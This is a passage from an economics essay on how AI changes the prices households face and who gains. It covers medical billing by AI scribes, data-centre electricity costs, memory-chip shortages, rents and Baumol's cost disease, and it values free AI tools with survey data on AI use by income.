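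The insurance rules that determine who gains from a saving also determine who pays for higher billing. If an AI scribe causes a visit to be billed one level higher, adding $50 to the price, a Medicare patient pays $10 more, a Medicaid patient pays nothing more, and a worker who has not yet met the deductible (the amount a patient pays before insurance starts) pays the full $50.

Insurers have begun to cut payments in response. Dai and colleagues report that from October 2025 Cigna automatically lowered many high-level claims by one level unless the notes clearly supported them. Such cuts also affect practices that never bought the software, which the Peterson institute says are more often small, rural and independent. Their patients could end up with fewer doctors nearby because large hospital groups billed more.

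### Different inflation for rich and poor patients

All the calculations so far assume that rich and poor patients face the same price changes. *Health Inflation Inequality*, a 2024 working paper by Xavier Jaravel, Jonathan Kolstad, Kurt Lavetti and Michael Nguyen-Mason, uses evidence from Utah. In his work on distributional indices, Jaravel summarises the paper as finding that inflation within health care has been lower for the rich, but he does not say by how much.

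If health care prices rose one percentage point a year faster for poor households than for rich ones, poor households' overall inflation would be about 0.1 points higher, using the survey's budget shares. If third-party payments are counted, health care is about a quarter of consumption and the effect would be about 0.25 points, nearly as large as the inflation gap between the bottom and top quintiles in the standard BLS index. Utah may not represent the country, because it had the lowest health spending per person of any state in 2020, at $7,522 against a national average of $10,191.

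AI could widen a gap between rich and poor households if the clinics that serve richer patients were the first to use it to cut prices. So far, however, billing evidence shows that large hospital groups adopted the tools first and their bills went up.

### Cheaper treatments and higher spending

Total health spending can rise even when each treatment gets cheaper. In the late 1980s surgeons began to remove gallbladders through small incisions, which cut hospital stays and recovery time. In a 1993 study of one American health plan, Antonio Legorreta and colleagues found that each operation cost about 25% less after the change. But patients who would once have lived with the pain now chose surgery. The number of operations rose by more than half, and total spending on them rose by about 11%.

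Insurance strengthens this effect, because patients pay little of the price. In *How Do Low-Income Enrollees in the Affordable Care Act Marketplaces Respond to Cost Sharing?*, Lavetti, DeLeire and Ziebarth (2023) found from Utah insurance claims that low-income people spent more on care when their plan charged them a smaller share of the bill. If AI made diagnosis nearly free, doctors would also find more illness to treat. Free medical advice from chatbots could have the same effect or replace some visits.

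New treatments also raise health spending. The American Hospital Association reports that health spending has been growing by more than 7% a year, while CMS expects health prices to rise by only about 2.5% a year through 2026. Most of the growth therefore comes from more care and more expensive kinds of care. ADvancing States' *National Health Expenditure Projections, 2025–34* lists GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and obesity, as one cause. CMS projects that spending will reach $9.0 trillion in 2034, or 20.6% of GDP, according to CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. If AI speeds up drug discovery, drugmakers will still hold patents and can charge high prices for years.

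Higher spending on a better treatment can leave patients better off. In 1998 David Cutler and colleagues found that a conventional price index for treating heart attacks rose quickly, while an index that counted the extra months of life patients gained fell. But people who don't receive a new treatment also help pay for it. If a drug adds $500 to every family premium in a firm, the increase is 1.25% of pay for someone earning $40,000 and 0.25% for someone earning $200,000. The low earner gains only if someone in the family needs the drug and can afford the copayment.

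### Where taxes pay for care

In a tax-funded system, savings from AI can go towards lower taxes, shorter waits or more care. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,000 women published in 2023, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found at least as many cancers. In Sweden, that frees specialists for other patients. Some American clinics have instead charged women an extra $40 or more to have AI check their scans.

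In 2025 the British government set the National Health Service a target of 2% productivity growth a year, and it plans to spend the savings on care. Shorter waits are worth most to people who are often ill and can't afford to go private, who tend to be older and poorer, so the plan would favour poorer households without the gains appearing in any price index. A tax cut instead would usually give more money to higher-income households, because they pay more tax. Medical bills matter less in Britain than in America, although Dai and colleagues note that the English system also ties some payments to recorded diagnoses.

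Whether there will be a saving to share is less clear. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model countries that tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education from taxes. The economy has a private sector and a public one. Machines do some tasks in each, people do the rest, and AI increases the machines' share. The model implies this rule:

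price of public services relative to private goods = (wage ÷ cost of a machine doing the same work)^(private automation share − public automation share)

Suppose machines do 40% of private tasks and 25% of tasks in public services such as health care, and labour costs 25% more than a machine for the same work. Public services are then 3.4% more expensive relative to private goods than they would be if both sectors were equally automated. If AI raises the machine shares to 45% and 27.5%, wages rise by about 2%, because the private sector produces more per worker, and the relative price of public services rises by a further 0.9%. Even if automation rose by five percentage points in both sectors, the relative price of public services would rise by about 0.3%, because they use more labour and labour now costs more. An hour's pay still buys more health care than before, but the gain is smaller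 than for private goods.

Bastani and colleagues fit the model to the 27 EU countries. In their main scenario, automation advances twice as fast in the private sector as in the public sector, and output grows by 12%. If governments expand public services in line with what people want, the budget deficit before interest payments widens by nearly 1% of output. Rising service costs account for less than 0.1 percentage points of that. Almost all the rest comes from income moving from wages to profits, which governments tax less.

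If governments instead hold services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output, but people get no more health care or schooling even as their demand for both grows with their incomes. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, less than the 11.3% that people would want. Richer households could buy the difference privately, while poorer ones would have to wait.

The model assumes that cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments raise them only in line with prices or wages, the saving outweighs the pressure on the budget in every EU scenario. Poorer households then pay for the public services they use through benefits that are smaller relative to everyone else's income. The result also depends on who owns the capital. If foreign investors supply all the extra capital, the budget worsens even when services stay at their current level, because less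 of the income can be taxed.

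## Housing, food, electricity and electronics

Poorer households spend most of their money on things that AI has barely affected. In 2024, housing, food, health care and education together made up about 71% of spending in the bottom quintile and 62% in the top one. If AI left the prices of all four unchanged and made everything else 10% cheaper, the bottom quintile would save 2.9% of its spending and the top one 3.8%. Meanwhile, companies' spending on building AI has raised the prices of electricity and electronics.

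### Cowen's case for slow change

The economist Tyler Cowen picked out the same four categories in a July 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress*. He asked how soon AI would lower living costs for ordinary Americans. He is optimistic about the technology but expects it to lower those costs slowly, because land, law and institutions hold prices up. He gives no estimates and looks mainly at the next five years.

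He argues that the rental shortage is on the supply side and that even very powerful AI can't remove it. AI could raise rents by making it more profitable for talented people to live near each other. But it might also let more people work from remote places such as Maine, where they would pay less for housing even if no home's rent fell.

Cowen expects AI to lower food prices over about twenty years through better crops, irrigation and weather forecasts. New farming methods spread slowly, and he points out that much of rural Mexico still does not use tractors. In the meantime, AI's demand for energy could raise food prices. He also expects AI to bring new medical treatments and longer lives, which would be worth the money but would raise total health spending.

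Education has already become cheaper for motivated people who learn from AI. But early schooling costs as much as before, students still have to pay for a recognised degree, and Cowen doubts that AI will soon motivate everyone else.

Official prices have not fallen enough to contradict him. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, rent rose by 2.8% in the year to June 2026, food by 3.0%, medical care by 2.0% and college tuition by 1.8%. Prices excluding food and energy rose by 2.6%, slightly less than rent and food but slightly more than medical care and tuition.

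Cowen's categories include some office work. AI might reduce estate agents' commissions, for example, even if no more houses are built. A 5% commission on a $400,000 home is $20,000. But lower commissions would mostly help people who buy and sell homes, and about half of the bottom quintile rent.

### What robots could change

The main reply to Cowen is that AI will also do physical work, so the cost of physical goods should fall too once robots can build, farm and deliver. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the boldest version of this argument in a 2021 essay, which imagined housing, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. His example was a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, so it left out the cost of land.

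More specific forecasts have done badly so far. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX predicted that driverless electric taxis would save the average American family more than $5,600 a year and would provide 95% of passenger miles within ten years of approval, which it expected around 2021. Robotaxis now operate in several cities but carry a tiny share of passengers. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with $14 to $16 for a Lyft or Uber with a human driver.

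American farms receive about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, according to the Department of Agriculture, and hired labour is about a tenth of farm costs. By a rough calculation, robots that did all the hired work for free would cut food prices by about 1.6%. Transport takes about 4 cents of the food dollar, and drivers' pay is roughly 40% of the cost of running a truck, so free driverless trucks would cut food prices by about another 1.6%.

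Much more of the cost of food comes from factories, shops and restaurants than from farms. Across the supply chain, labour accounts for about half of each dollar spent on food. If robots halved that cost and sellers passed on the saving, food would be 25% cheaper, saving the bottom quintile about 4.0% of its total spending and the top quintile about 3.4%. Few of the AI savings discussed so far come close to that size, and this one would favour poorer households. But many of the cooks, cashiers and drivers who lost pay as a result would belong to those households.

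Housing prices would respond more slowly. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Home Builders, construction made up 64% of the price of a new house. If labour is a third of construction costs and robots halve labour costs, a new house becomes about 11% cheaper. But the United States adds only about 1% to its housing stock each year, so rents on existing homes would fall gradually, and only where builders could get permission to build more. Robots would also not reduce the cost that land-use rules add to land. Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated in 2021 that these rules added more than $400,000 to the price of a quarter-acre plot in the San Francisco area.

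Construction also has a poor record of adopting new methods. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in American construction fell by about 40% between 1970 and 2020, while computers spread through the rest of the economy. I would put more weight on this decline than on any forecast about robots, though the forecasts could eventually turn out right.

### Baumol's cost disease

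Baumol's cost disease can make a service more expensive even if AI is never used to provide it. William Baumol and William Bowen described the effect in the 1960s using the example of live music. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs.

AI can have the same effect. For example, an accountant and a hairdresser each earn $20 an hour, and a set of accounts and a haircut each take one hour, so both cost $20. AI then lets the accountant finish in half an hour. Competition for workers raises pay in both jobs to $30, because otherwise hairdressers would leave for accounting. The accounts now cost $15 and the haircut $30.

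Anyone living on wages is better off, since an hour's pay still buys one haircut and now buys two sets of accounts, but people on fixed or indexed incomes may not be. If the average household spends half its budget on each service, the price index rises by 12.5%, and so do benefits linked to it. A pensioner on these benefits who spends 80% on haircuts and 20% on accounts sees prices rise by 35% and can buy about a sixth less.

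In 2008 William Nordhaus found that American industries with slower productivity growth had faster price growth, almost one for one. Recent prices loosely fit this pattern. In the year to June 2026, when overall inflation was 3.5%, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded price rises of 4.4% for haircuts, 7.0% for vehicle maintenance and repair and 10.7% for home health care, but only 3.5% for day care, which is just as hands-on. AI has probably had little to do with these increases so far.

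Baumol's effect doesn't always hurt the poor most, because richer households spend more of their budgets on some labour-intensive services, such as restaurant meals, cleaners and private schools. Home care and car repairs take up more of the budgets of older and middle-income people. The effect could also reverse if AI pushes office workers into hands-on jobs, as Athey and Scott Morton argue.

### When savings turn into higher rents

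Unlike the number of hairdressers, the amount of land in a good location doesn't grow when people pay more for it. Suppose AI saves families in a city an average of $100 a month. Some use the money to look for a flat nearer to work or a better school. The number of such flats hasn't changed, so the families bid against each other and rents rise. Landlords get part of the saving, and a tenant who saved less than average can end up worse off.

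Whether cheaper automated goods push up rents depends on how much more of those goods people buy. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that automation makes cheaper, one good in fixed supply, such as land, and everything else. In this model, rents on the fixed good rise only if total spending on the automated good falls. If people buy so much more of it that they spend as much as before, they have no extra money to bid for land.

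In the table, a town has $100 to spend apart from its income from land. It spends $40 on the automated good, and its land rent is half of the remaining $60, or $30. The price of the automated good then falls by 75%.

| Purchases of the automated good | Spending on it | Land rent |
|---|---|---|
| Double | $20 | $40 |
| Rise fourfold | $40 | $30 |
| Rise sixfold | $60 | $20 |

The model is theoretical, and its numerical results are simulations. It assumes full competition and leaves out new construction and migration, both of which would limit rent increases. Song used AI extensively to derive the results, but the condition itself follows from simple accounting if people divide what is left between land and other things in fixed proportions.

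The pattern in the first row appears to have been common for necessities. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics history of household budgets, food fell from about 43% of American spending in 1901 to 13% in 2002–03, and clothing fell from 14% to 4%, while housing rose from 23% to 33%. Better and larger homes explain part of the increase in housing's share, but house prices also rose. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied 14 rich countries and attributed about 80% of the rise in real house prices after the Second World War to land.

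AI services may behave differently, at least at first. Households and firms have responded to cheaper AI by using far more of it, and the industry is absorbing resources rather than releasing them. By Song's condition, AI should not yet be pushing up rents across the country. It can still raise them locally, where highly paid AI workers cluster. In late 2025, rental listing sites reported that rents in San Francisco were rising faster than in almost any other large American city.

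The effect on inequality depends on who owns the land. About half of households in the bottom quintile own their homes, compared with almost nine in ten in the top quintile, and a homeowner with a paid-off house is largely protected from higher rents. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2019 that when machines replace workers and land stays scarce, landowners can gain so much that workers lose. A government could tax land to compensate workers, since a tax does not reduce the amount of land.

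### What the AI boom has added to prices

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimated in July 2026 that AI had added about 0.2 percentage points to American inflation, close to Abo-Zaid's estimate for earlier years. According to Wallace's *AI is making your life more expensive*, Zandi told CNN that households had to spend just over $375 more than a year earlier to buy the same things.

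Moody's two figures, 0.2% and $375, are consistent only on a broad measure of consumption. The average household spent about $82,000 in the 2025 Consumer Expenditure Surveys, and 0.2% of that is $164. Consumption per household in the national accounts, which include what employers and governments pay, is probably above $155,000, and $375 is 0.24% of that. For the bills that households pay themselves, $164 is the better estimate.

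If every household's prices rose by 0.2%, the bottom quintile would pay about $76 more and the top quintile about $319 more. That is 0.4% of income at the bottom and 0.1% at the top. The actual burden depends on what each household buys, because the increases are concentrated in a few categories. AI is also far from the main cause of recent inflation. Petrol prices rose by 26.7% in the year to June 2026, which alone added about 0.8 percentage points to inflation.

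The effect of data centres on housing costs is harder to trace. Data centres compete with house builders for electricians, copper and wiring, and construction wages have risen faster than other wages. An analyst at Macquarie told CNN that this could be pushing up house prices. There is no sign of this effect in rents yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that shelter costs rose by 3.0% in the year to August 2026, less than overall prices.

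The boom has also raised the value of technology shares. According to a CBS News report on computer prices and the chip shortage, economists think shareholders are spending part of this wealth, which adds to inflation. Rich households hold most shares, so they receive most of this wealth, while everyone pays the higher prices.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Electricity is the AI-related price that matters most to poorer households. It takes roughly 3.5% of spending in the bottom quintile and 1.5% in the top one. Electricity prices rose by 4.0% in the year to June 2026, which costs a household in the bottom quintile about $53 a year (0.14% of its spending) and one in the top quintile about $96 (0.06%). Wallace reports that residential prices rose about twice as fast in 2025 as in earlier years. A Barclays economist called this one of the clearest signs of demand from data centres.

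Researchers disagree about how much of the increase data centres caused. A data centre can raise or lower a household's bill. For example, if homes and businesses in a region use 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and the network costs $600 million a year, they pay 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for the network. If generation costs another 5 cents, the price is 11 cents. A data centre that uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours without needing new lines cuts the network cost to 5 cents and the price to 10 cents. But if power stations are already close to full capacity, its demand might raise the cost of generation to 6.5 cents, and everyone would pay 11.5 cents.

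Studies of the years before 2025 mostly find that the first effect was larger. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity demand jumped between 2019 and 2024 had lower prices overall, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). They attributed most of the rise in rates to spending on poles, wires and protection against disasters. The American Public Power Association notes that this correlation does not prove that growing demand lowered prices, since data centres may choose places where power is cheap.

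*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten et al., 2026) estimates how data centres affected residential electricity prices across US states. Because electricity prices may also influence where data centres are built, the study predicts their locations from the 1947 plan for America's interstate highways, which recent prices can't have influenced. EPRI (2026), the utility-funded research institute that published the study, reports that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5%. The average customer's state increased its capacity by about 160% between 2019 and 2024, which implies prices about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been.

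The method assumes that the highway plan affected electricity prices only through data centres. Highways also influenced where people and factories settled, and dense areas cost less to supply, so some of the 5% may not be due to data centres. The data also end in 2024, before much of the AI boom. AEI, a free-market think tank sceptical of blaming data centres, says the Berkeley work's findings about the past might not hold in the future.

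There is more evidence of higher prices where power is scarce. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that the Berkeley result does not hold in PJM, the grid that stretches from New Jersey to Chicago. It also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average rise in retail rates in some counties after their first data centre opened. A University of Southern California study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt, summarised by the National Center for Energy Analytics, measured wholesale prices where data centres connect to the grid. The part of the price that reflects congested lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the first year, or about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

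PJM, whose grid serves about 67 million people, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor found that data centres in the 2026 forecast added $7.3 billion to the cost of one such auction, according to Straight Arrow News' *Surging energy prices drive inflation to 3%*. If households pay in proportion to their electricity use, a little over a third of the total, the added cost is about $100 per household.

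Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen in Texas if developers completed all 371 projects they had announced, with 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030. For a home that uses 13,500 kilowatt-hours a year, close to the Texan average, the results are:

| Scenario | Increase per kilowatt-hour | Increase per year |
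|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 cents | $221 |
| New gas power stations near the data centres | 0.92 cents | $124 |
| Data centres pay no share of transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $252 |

Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase in the main case, and new transmission lines for the rest. Developers often announce projects that they never build, so the table probably overstates the rise. An extra $221 would be about 0.6% of the average bottom-quintile household's spending. A top-quintile household that used twice as much electricity would pay $442 more, or 0.3% of its spending.

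Data centres probably did not raise the average American's electricity bill before 2025, but they have probably raised bills since then in regions short of power, above all in PJM. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) similarly concludes that data centres mostly have not raised bills so far. Residential electricity prices rose by about 20% between 2021 and 2024, mainly for other reasons.

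Regional inflation figures can't settle the matter. In the year to June 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded overall inflation of 5.4% in Philadelphia, which is in PJM, and 0.8% in Houston, but heating oil, which many homes in the Northeast use, rose by 42.9%. The rules for how regulators divide network costs between data centres and homes, and for how much help low-income customers get with energy bills, matter more for poor households.

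### Memory chips, computers and phones

AI data centres need large amounts of fast memory. Chipmakers earn more from it than from ordinary memory, so they have shifted production towards it, which leaves less memory for laptops and phones. In *Laptop prices are exploding in 2026*, Varghese (2026) reports that prices of DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by about 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and that analysts expected a further 63% rise in the second. Together those rises would more than triple the price. An IT technician told Bloomberg in June that memory he had bought for $100 six months earlier now cost $300.

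Manufacturers have passed much of this on to buyers. Laptops from Dell, HP and Lenovo cost 15% to 30% more in 2026, according to Varghese, and Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by about 25%. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects PC prices to rise by about 17% over the year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official index shows much smaller changes. Computers and related devices were 0.8% cheaper in June 2026 than a year earlier, and smartphones were 11.9% cheaper. The bureau counts a more powerful machine at the same price as a price cut, which offsets part of the rise in shop prices. The increases have since started to show in the index. Computer prices rose by 3.8% in August, 1.4% in September and 0.5% in October, or 5.8% in three months, while smartphone prices were flat overall. According to Counterpoint Research, computer prices had risen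 year on year only once in the 15 years before this shortage, during the pandemic.

The quality adjustment makes sense for an average price index but can mislead about the prices poorer households face. Someone who needs a basic laptop for job applications gains little from a faster processor and still has to find the extra money. A memory shortage also raises the prices of cheap devices by the largest percentage. If a maker passes on a $60 increase in memory costs, a $300 laptop becomes 20% more expensive and a $1,500 laptop with the same memory only 4%. Manufacturers can respond by dropping their cheapest models, and ConsumerAffairs warns shoppers to expect fewer of them. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in British groceries, where the cheapest products rose most in price.

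The increase is small for most households. Computers make up about 0.3% of the consumer price index, so a 17% rise would cost the average household about $45 a year. People may notice the rise more than this suggests. Eric Johnson of Columbia Business School told CBS News that "phones are the new milk", meaning that people now judge the cost of living partly by what a phone costs. Analysts expect the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027 and prices to ease afterwards, so households that can postpone buying a new device may avoid most of the increase. Those whose only computer breaks before prices ease will pay the higher price.

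## Free AI tools and services that poorer households rarely buy

AI has so far lowered few household bills, but it has given people help they did not previously buy. A tenant can ask a chatbot about a lease and a pupil can get help with algebra, usually for free. The first-order rule weights each price decline by its share of the household's budget, so the measured gain is zero for these families, who spend nothing on lawyers or tutors.

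### What a budget share of zero hides

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to check a lease, but a tenant would pay at most $40 and so goes without. If AI cuts the price to $5, the tenant buys the advice and is $35 better off. The $35 is the tenant's consumer surplus, the difference between the price and the most the tenant would pay, which is called the reservation price. Brynjolfsson (2025), an economist at Stanford University, uses reservation prices to include new and free goods in measures of economic growth.

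When a price falls, households that would pay the new price but not the old one start to buy. Suppose AI cuts the price of checking a lease from $300 to $5, and 100 households have a lease to check. Three would pay more than $300, forty would pay $40 and the rest would pay less than $5. The three who already used a lawyer save $295 each, or $885 in total. The forty new buyers gain $35 each, or $1,400 in total, which the first-order rule leaves out.

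The new buyers may still gain less than the old ones as a share of their spending. If the three old buyers have the average budget of the top income quintile and the forty new ones have that of the bottom quintile, each old buyer gains 0.18% of yearly spending and each new buyer 0.09%. As a share of income, however, the new buyers gain more, at 0.19% compared with 0.10%. The dollar figure also understates how much the advice matters to a poor tenant, who may be at risk of losing a home but have only $40 to spare.

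Spending is only a rough guide to where people want help. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of AI models on everyday personal tasks, includes a survey of what people would pay for AI help with each task. It compares the answers with household spending, the wages of people who do such work, and how people feel while doing the task. The match is only moderate (R² of about 0.4).

### Valuing something that is free

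A free service has no price for an index to track. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) lists three ways to value one: by what it costs to provide, by the price of the paid version, or by asking users to choose between the service and a sum of money. The first two can be far from what the service is worth to a user. Someone who won't pay $20 a month for a better chatbot might value the free one at $2 or at $19.

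*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) proposes measuring the value of services with very large online choice experiments. Researchers ask each person whether they would give up a service for a month in return for a sum chosen at random. The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. A person's willingness to accept is the smallest sum they would take. Someone who gives up a paid service also stops paying for it, so their willingness to accept measures consumer surplus, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains.

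*The Digital Welfare of Nations* applied this method to 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Romania. The researchers offered each user between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. They told users that they might act on the choice, and 113 people received money. About 81% of users refused $5 and 24% refused $100. The median user wanted $31. Some users also chose the services they would miss most and least from short lists. The researchers used these answers to value nine other services, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, relative to Facebook. Together the ten services were worth $2.5 trillion a year, or about 6% of the countries' GDP.

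People in the poorest areas valued Facebook at about as many dollars as people in the richest areas did. If an American in the bottom income quintile and one in the top both value it at $31 a month ($372 a year), that is about 2% of average income in the bottom quintile and 0.1% in the top. This is the best evidence that free digital services favour the poor. They do so because rich and poor get the same product and neither can buy more of it.

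The comparison between countries is weaker. For each extra $10,000 of GDP per person, the value of the ten services as a share of GDP per person was about two percentage points lower. When each of the 13 countries counts equally, that difference roughly halves and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Facebook alone was worth about five times as much in Norway ($57 a month) as in Romania ($11), roughly matching the gap in GDP per person.

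The sample leaves out people who don't use Facebook. The researchers inferred wealth from where users seemed to live, and mistakes in those guesses would hide a real difference between rich and poor. Five of the eight researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research. People may want a lot of money to leave a social network only because their friends are on it. In a 2023 experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to quit TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to quit. This concern applies less to a chatbot, which is useful even if nobody else uses it.

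### What AI tools are worth to their users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for sums between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50 and the median user about $11. With around 115 million users, the average implies a total value of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, when there were more users but each valued AI slightly less.

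Most users gain little from AI, but a few gain a great deal. About 12% refused even $500 to give it up. If each of them values AI at exactly $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average, or about half of the measured surplus. Regular use and use at work are among the best predictors of placing a high value on AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the link between income and value as weak. In their first comparison, which controls only for personal characteristics, higher-income users were significantly more likely to turn down a given sum. When they compared users with similar habits, the difference halved and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests richer users value AI more partly because they use it more, so the first comparison is the better guide to who gains. The survey included only 173 people with household incomes below $25,000, or about 25 for each of the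 seven sums, which is too few to say much about the poor.

The average is probably too high. Respondents did not have to go through with their choice, unlike participants in the Facebook experiment, and they came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. About a quarter had a paid AI subscription, including subscriptions that employers pay for. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan, equal to about 4% of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users worldwide. Americans may subscribe more than other people, but the sample probably contains many AI enthusiasts.

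### Who uses AI

Free tools help only the people who use them, and richer people use them more. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) surveyed about 30,000 households about AI in June 2025. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more said they had used AI in the previous two months, against 40% in households earning under $25,000. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, puts the figure for the lower-income group at 42%.

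*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults conducted for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records of what households did on their home computers between 2021 and 2024.

| Measure of use | Lowest income group | Highest income group | Highest ÷ lowest |
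|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months, June 2025 | 40% | 77% | 1.9 |
| Adult uses chatbots, February 2026 | 41% | 66% | 1.6 |
| Household has used ChatGPT on a home computer, end of 2024 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Worker uses AI daily | 16% | Over 60% | Nearly 4 |

The Census figures exaggerate the gap, because they count use by anyone in the household and richer households are larger. If each person had a 40% chance of using AI, independently of the others, 40% of one-person households and 64% of two-person households would report using it. Pew asked people about their own use and found a smaller gap. The gap is widest for daily use, and frequent users gain the most.

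If every user, rich or poor, values AI at $124.50 a month, the Pew usage rates imply a rough average gain of $610 a year per lower-income adult and $990 per upper-income adult, including those who don't use AI. The top quintile spends about four times as much as the bottom one and has almost 16 times the income. Even if its households had twice as many adults, free AI would favour the poor relative to both spending and income. If rich users also valued AI twice as much as poor ones, it would favour the rich relative to spending but still favour the poor relative to income. About 59% of lower-income adults don't use AI and so gain nothing directly.

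Age explains part of the gap. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots but only 23% of those aged 65 and over, and the bottom income quintile contains many retired people. Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use them was a major reason. Only 5% thought they were highly likely to start within a year. Free chatbots have not attracted these people, so cheaper paid tools are unlikely to.

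Blank and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening. The gap in use between high-income and low-income households grew from 4.9 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 7.0 a year later. But use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, so the ratio of high-income to low-income use fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Differences in what people do online explain very little of the gap, because low-income households spent nearly as large a share of their browsing time in 2021 as high-income households on the kinds of sites that ChatGPT can replace. The data exclude phones, the only way many poorer Americans get online, so low-income use was probably higher than the table shows.

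### Time saved at home

AI can also save people time, which benefits them even if their bills stay the same. Time saved on household tasks does not appear in GDP. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes extending the American Time Use Survey to record it.

Blank and colleagues estimated how ChatGPT changed what adopters do online. Someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT and start studying at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore compared households of similar income, age and location whose browsing in 2021 made them more or less likely to adopt ChatGPT later. Time on sites such as Wikipedia and Quizlet made adoption more likely. Adoption did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as education and job hunting, but it raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points.

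Since households used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks, Blank and colleagues infer that it helped them get more done in the same time. Their model implies an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%. A gain is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. Their estimates imply that adopters spent about four and a half times as long on leisure sites as they would have otherwise, although ChatGPT took up only 0.4% of all browsing time at the end of 2024. The method divides a small effect on leisure by a small effect on adoption. If browsing habits in 2021 affected later leisure other than through ChatGPT adoption, this division would magnify the resulting error about fifty times.

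If the time savings are real, they went mostly to richer and younger households, because those adopted AI first. Among users, the benefits also seem to vary with income. Bailey reports that 53% of users earning over $150,000 said that AI made them more productive, against 30% of those earning under $25,000. But he also cites a survey of 81,000 users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which people at both ends of the wage scale reported the largest gains. Low-wage workers often said that AI let them do things they could not do before. Anthropic ran the survey, and all the respondents had chosen to use Claude.

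### Medical questions

According to USAFacts, only 4.5% of adults in the Census survey reported using AI instead of hiring a person, so most AI use seems to add to what households buy. Without AI, poorer people with medical questions more often get no help at all.

According to the policy group Texas 2036, 32% of Americans polled by KFF in February and March 2026 had used AI for health information in the past year, including 40% of the uninsured and 31% of the insured. Of those users, 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford a health professional. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, the figure was 32%, Medical Economics (2026) reports.

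A separate survey of more than 5,500 adults, conducted in late 2025 by Gallup and the non-profit West Health, found a larger difference. Gallup reports that 32% of users with household incomes under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Across all recent users, 14% turned to AI because they could not pay and another 27% because they did not want to, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026).

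More than half of users consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14% skipped a visit because of what AI told them. An uninsured patient who skips an unnecessary $150 visit saves $150, while a Medicaid patient saves little or nothing.

The harm from bad medical advice can far outweigh the money saved by skipping a doctor's visit. Medical Economics reports that ChatGPT Health, a medical version of the chatbot, missed half of the emergencies in its first independent safety test. Newer models may do better. But people without a regular doctor often can't check an alarming or reassuring answer the way other patients can, so those with the most to gain from free medical advice are also the most exposed to its mistakes.

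### Legal advice and tutoring

The unmet need for legal help is larger still. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems, such as evictions and debts. They sought help with about a fifth of their problems. Nearly half of those who had not sought help gave cost as a reason.

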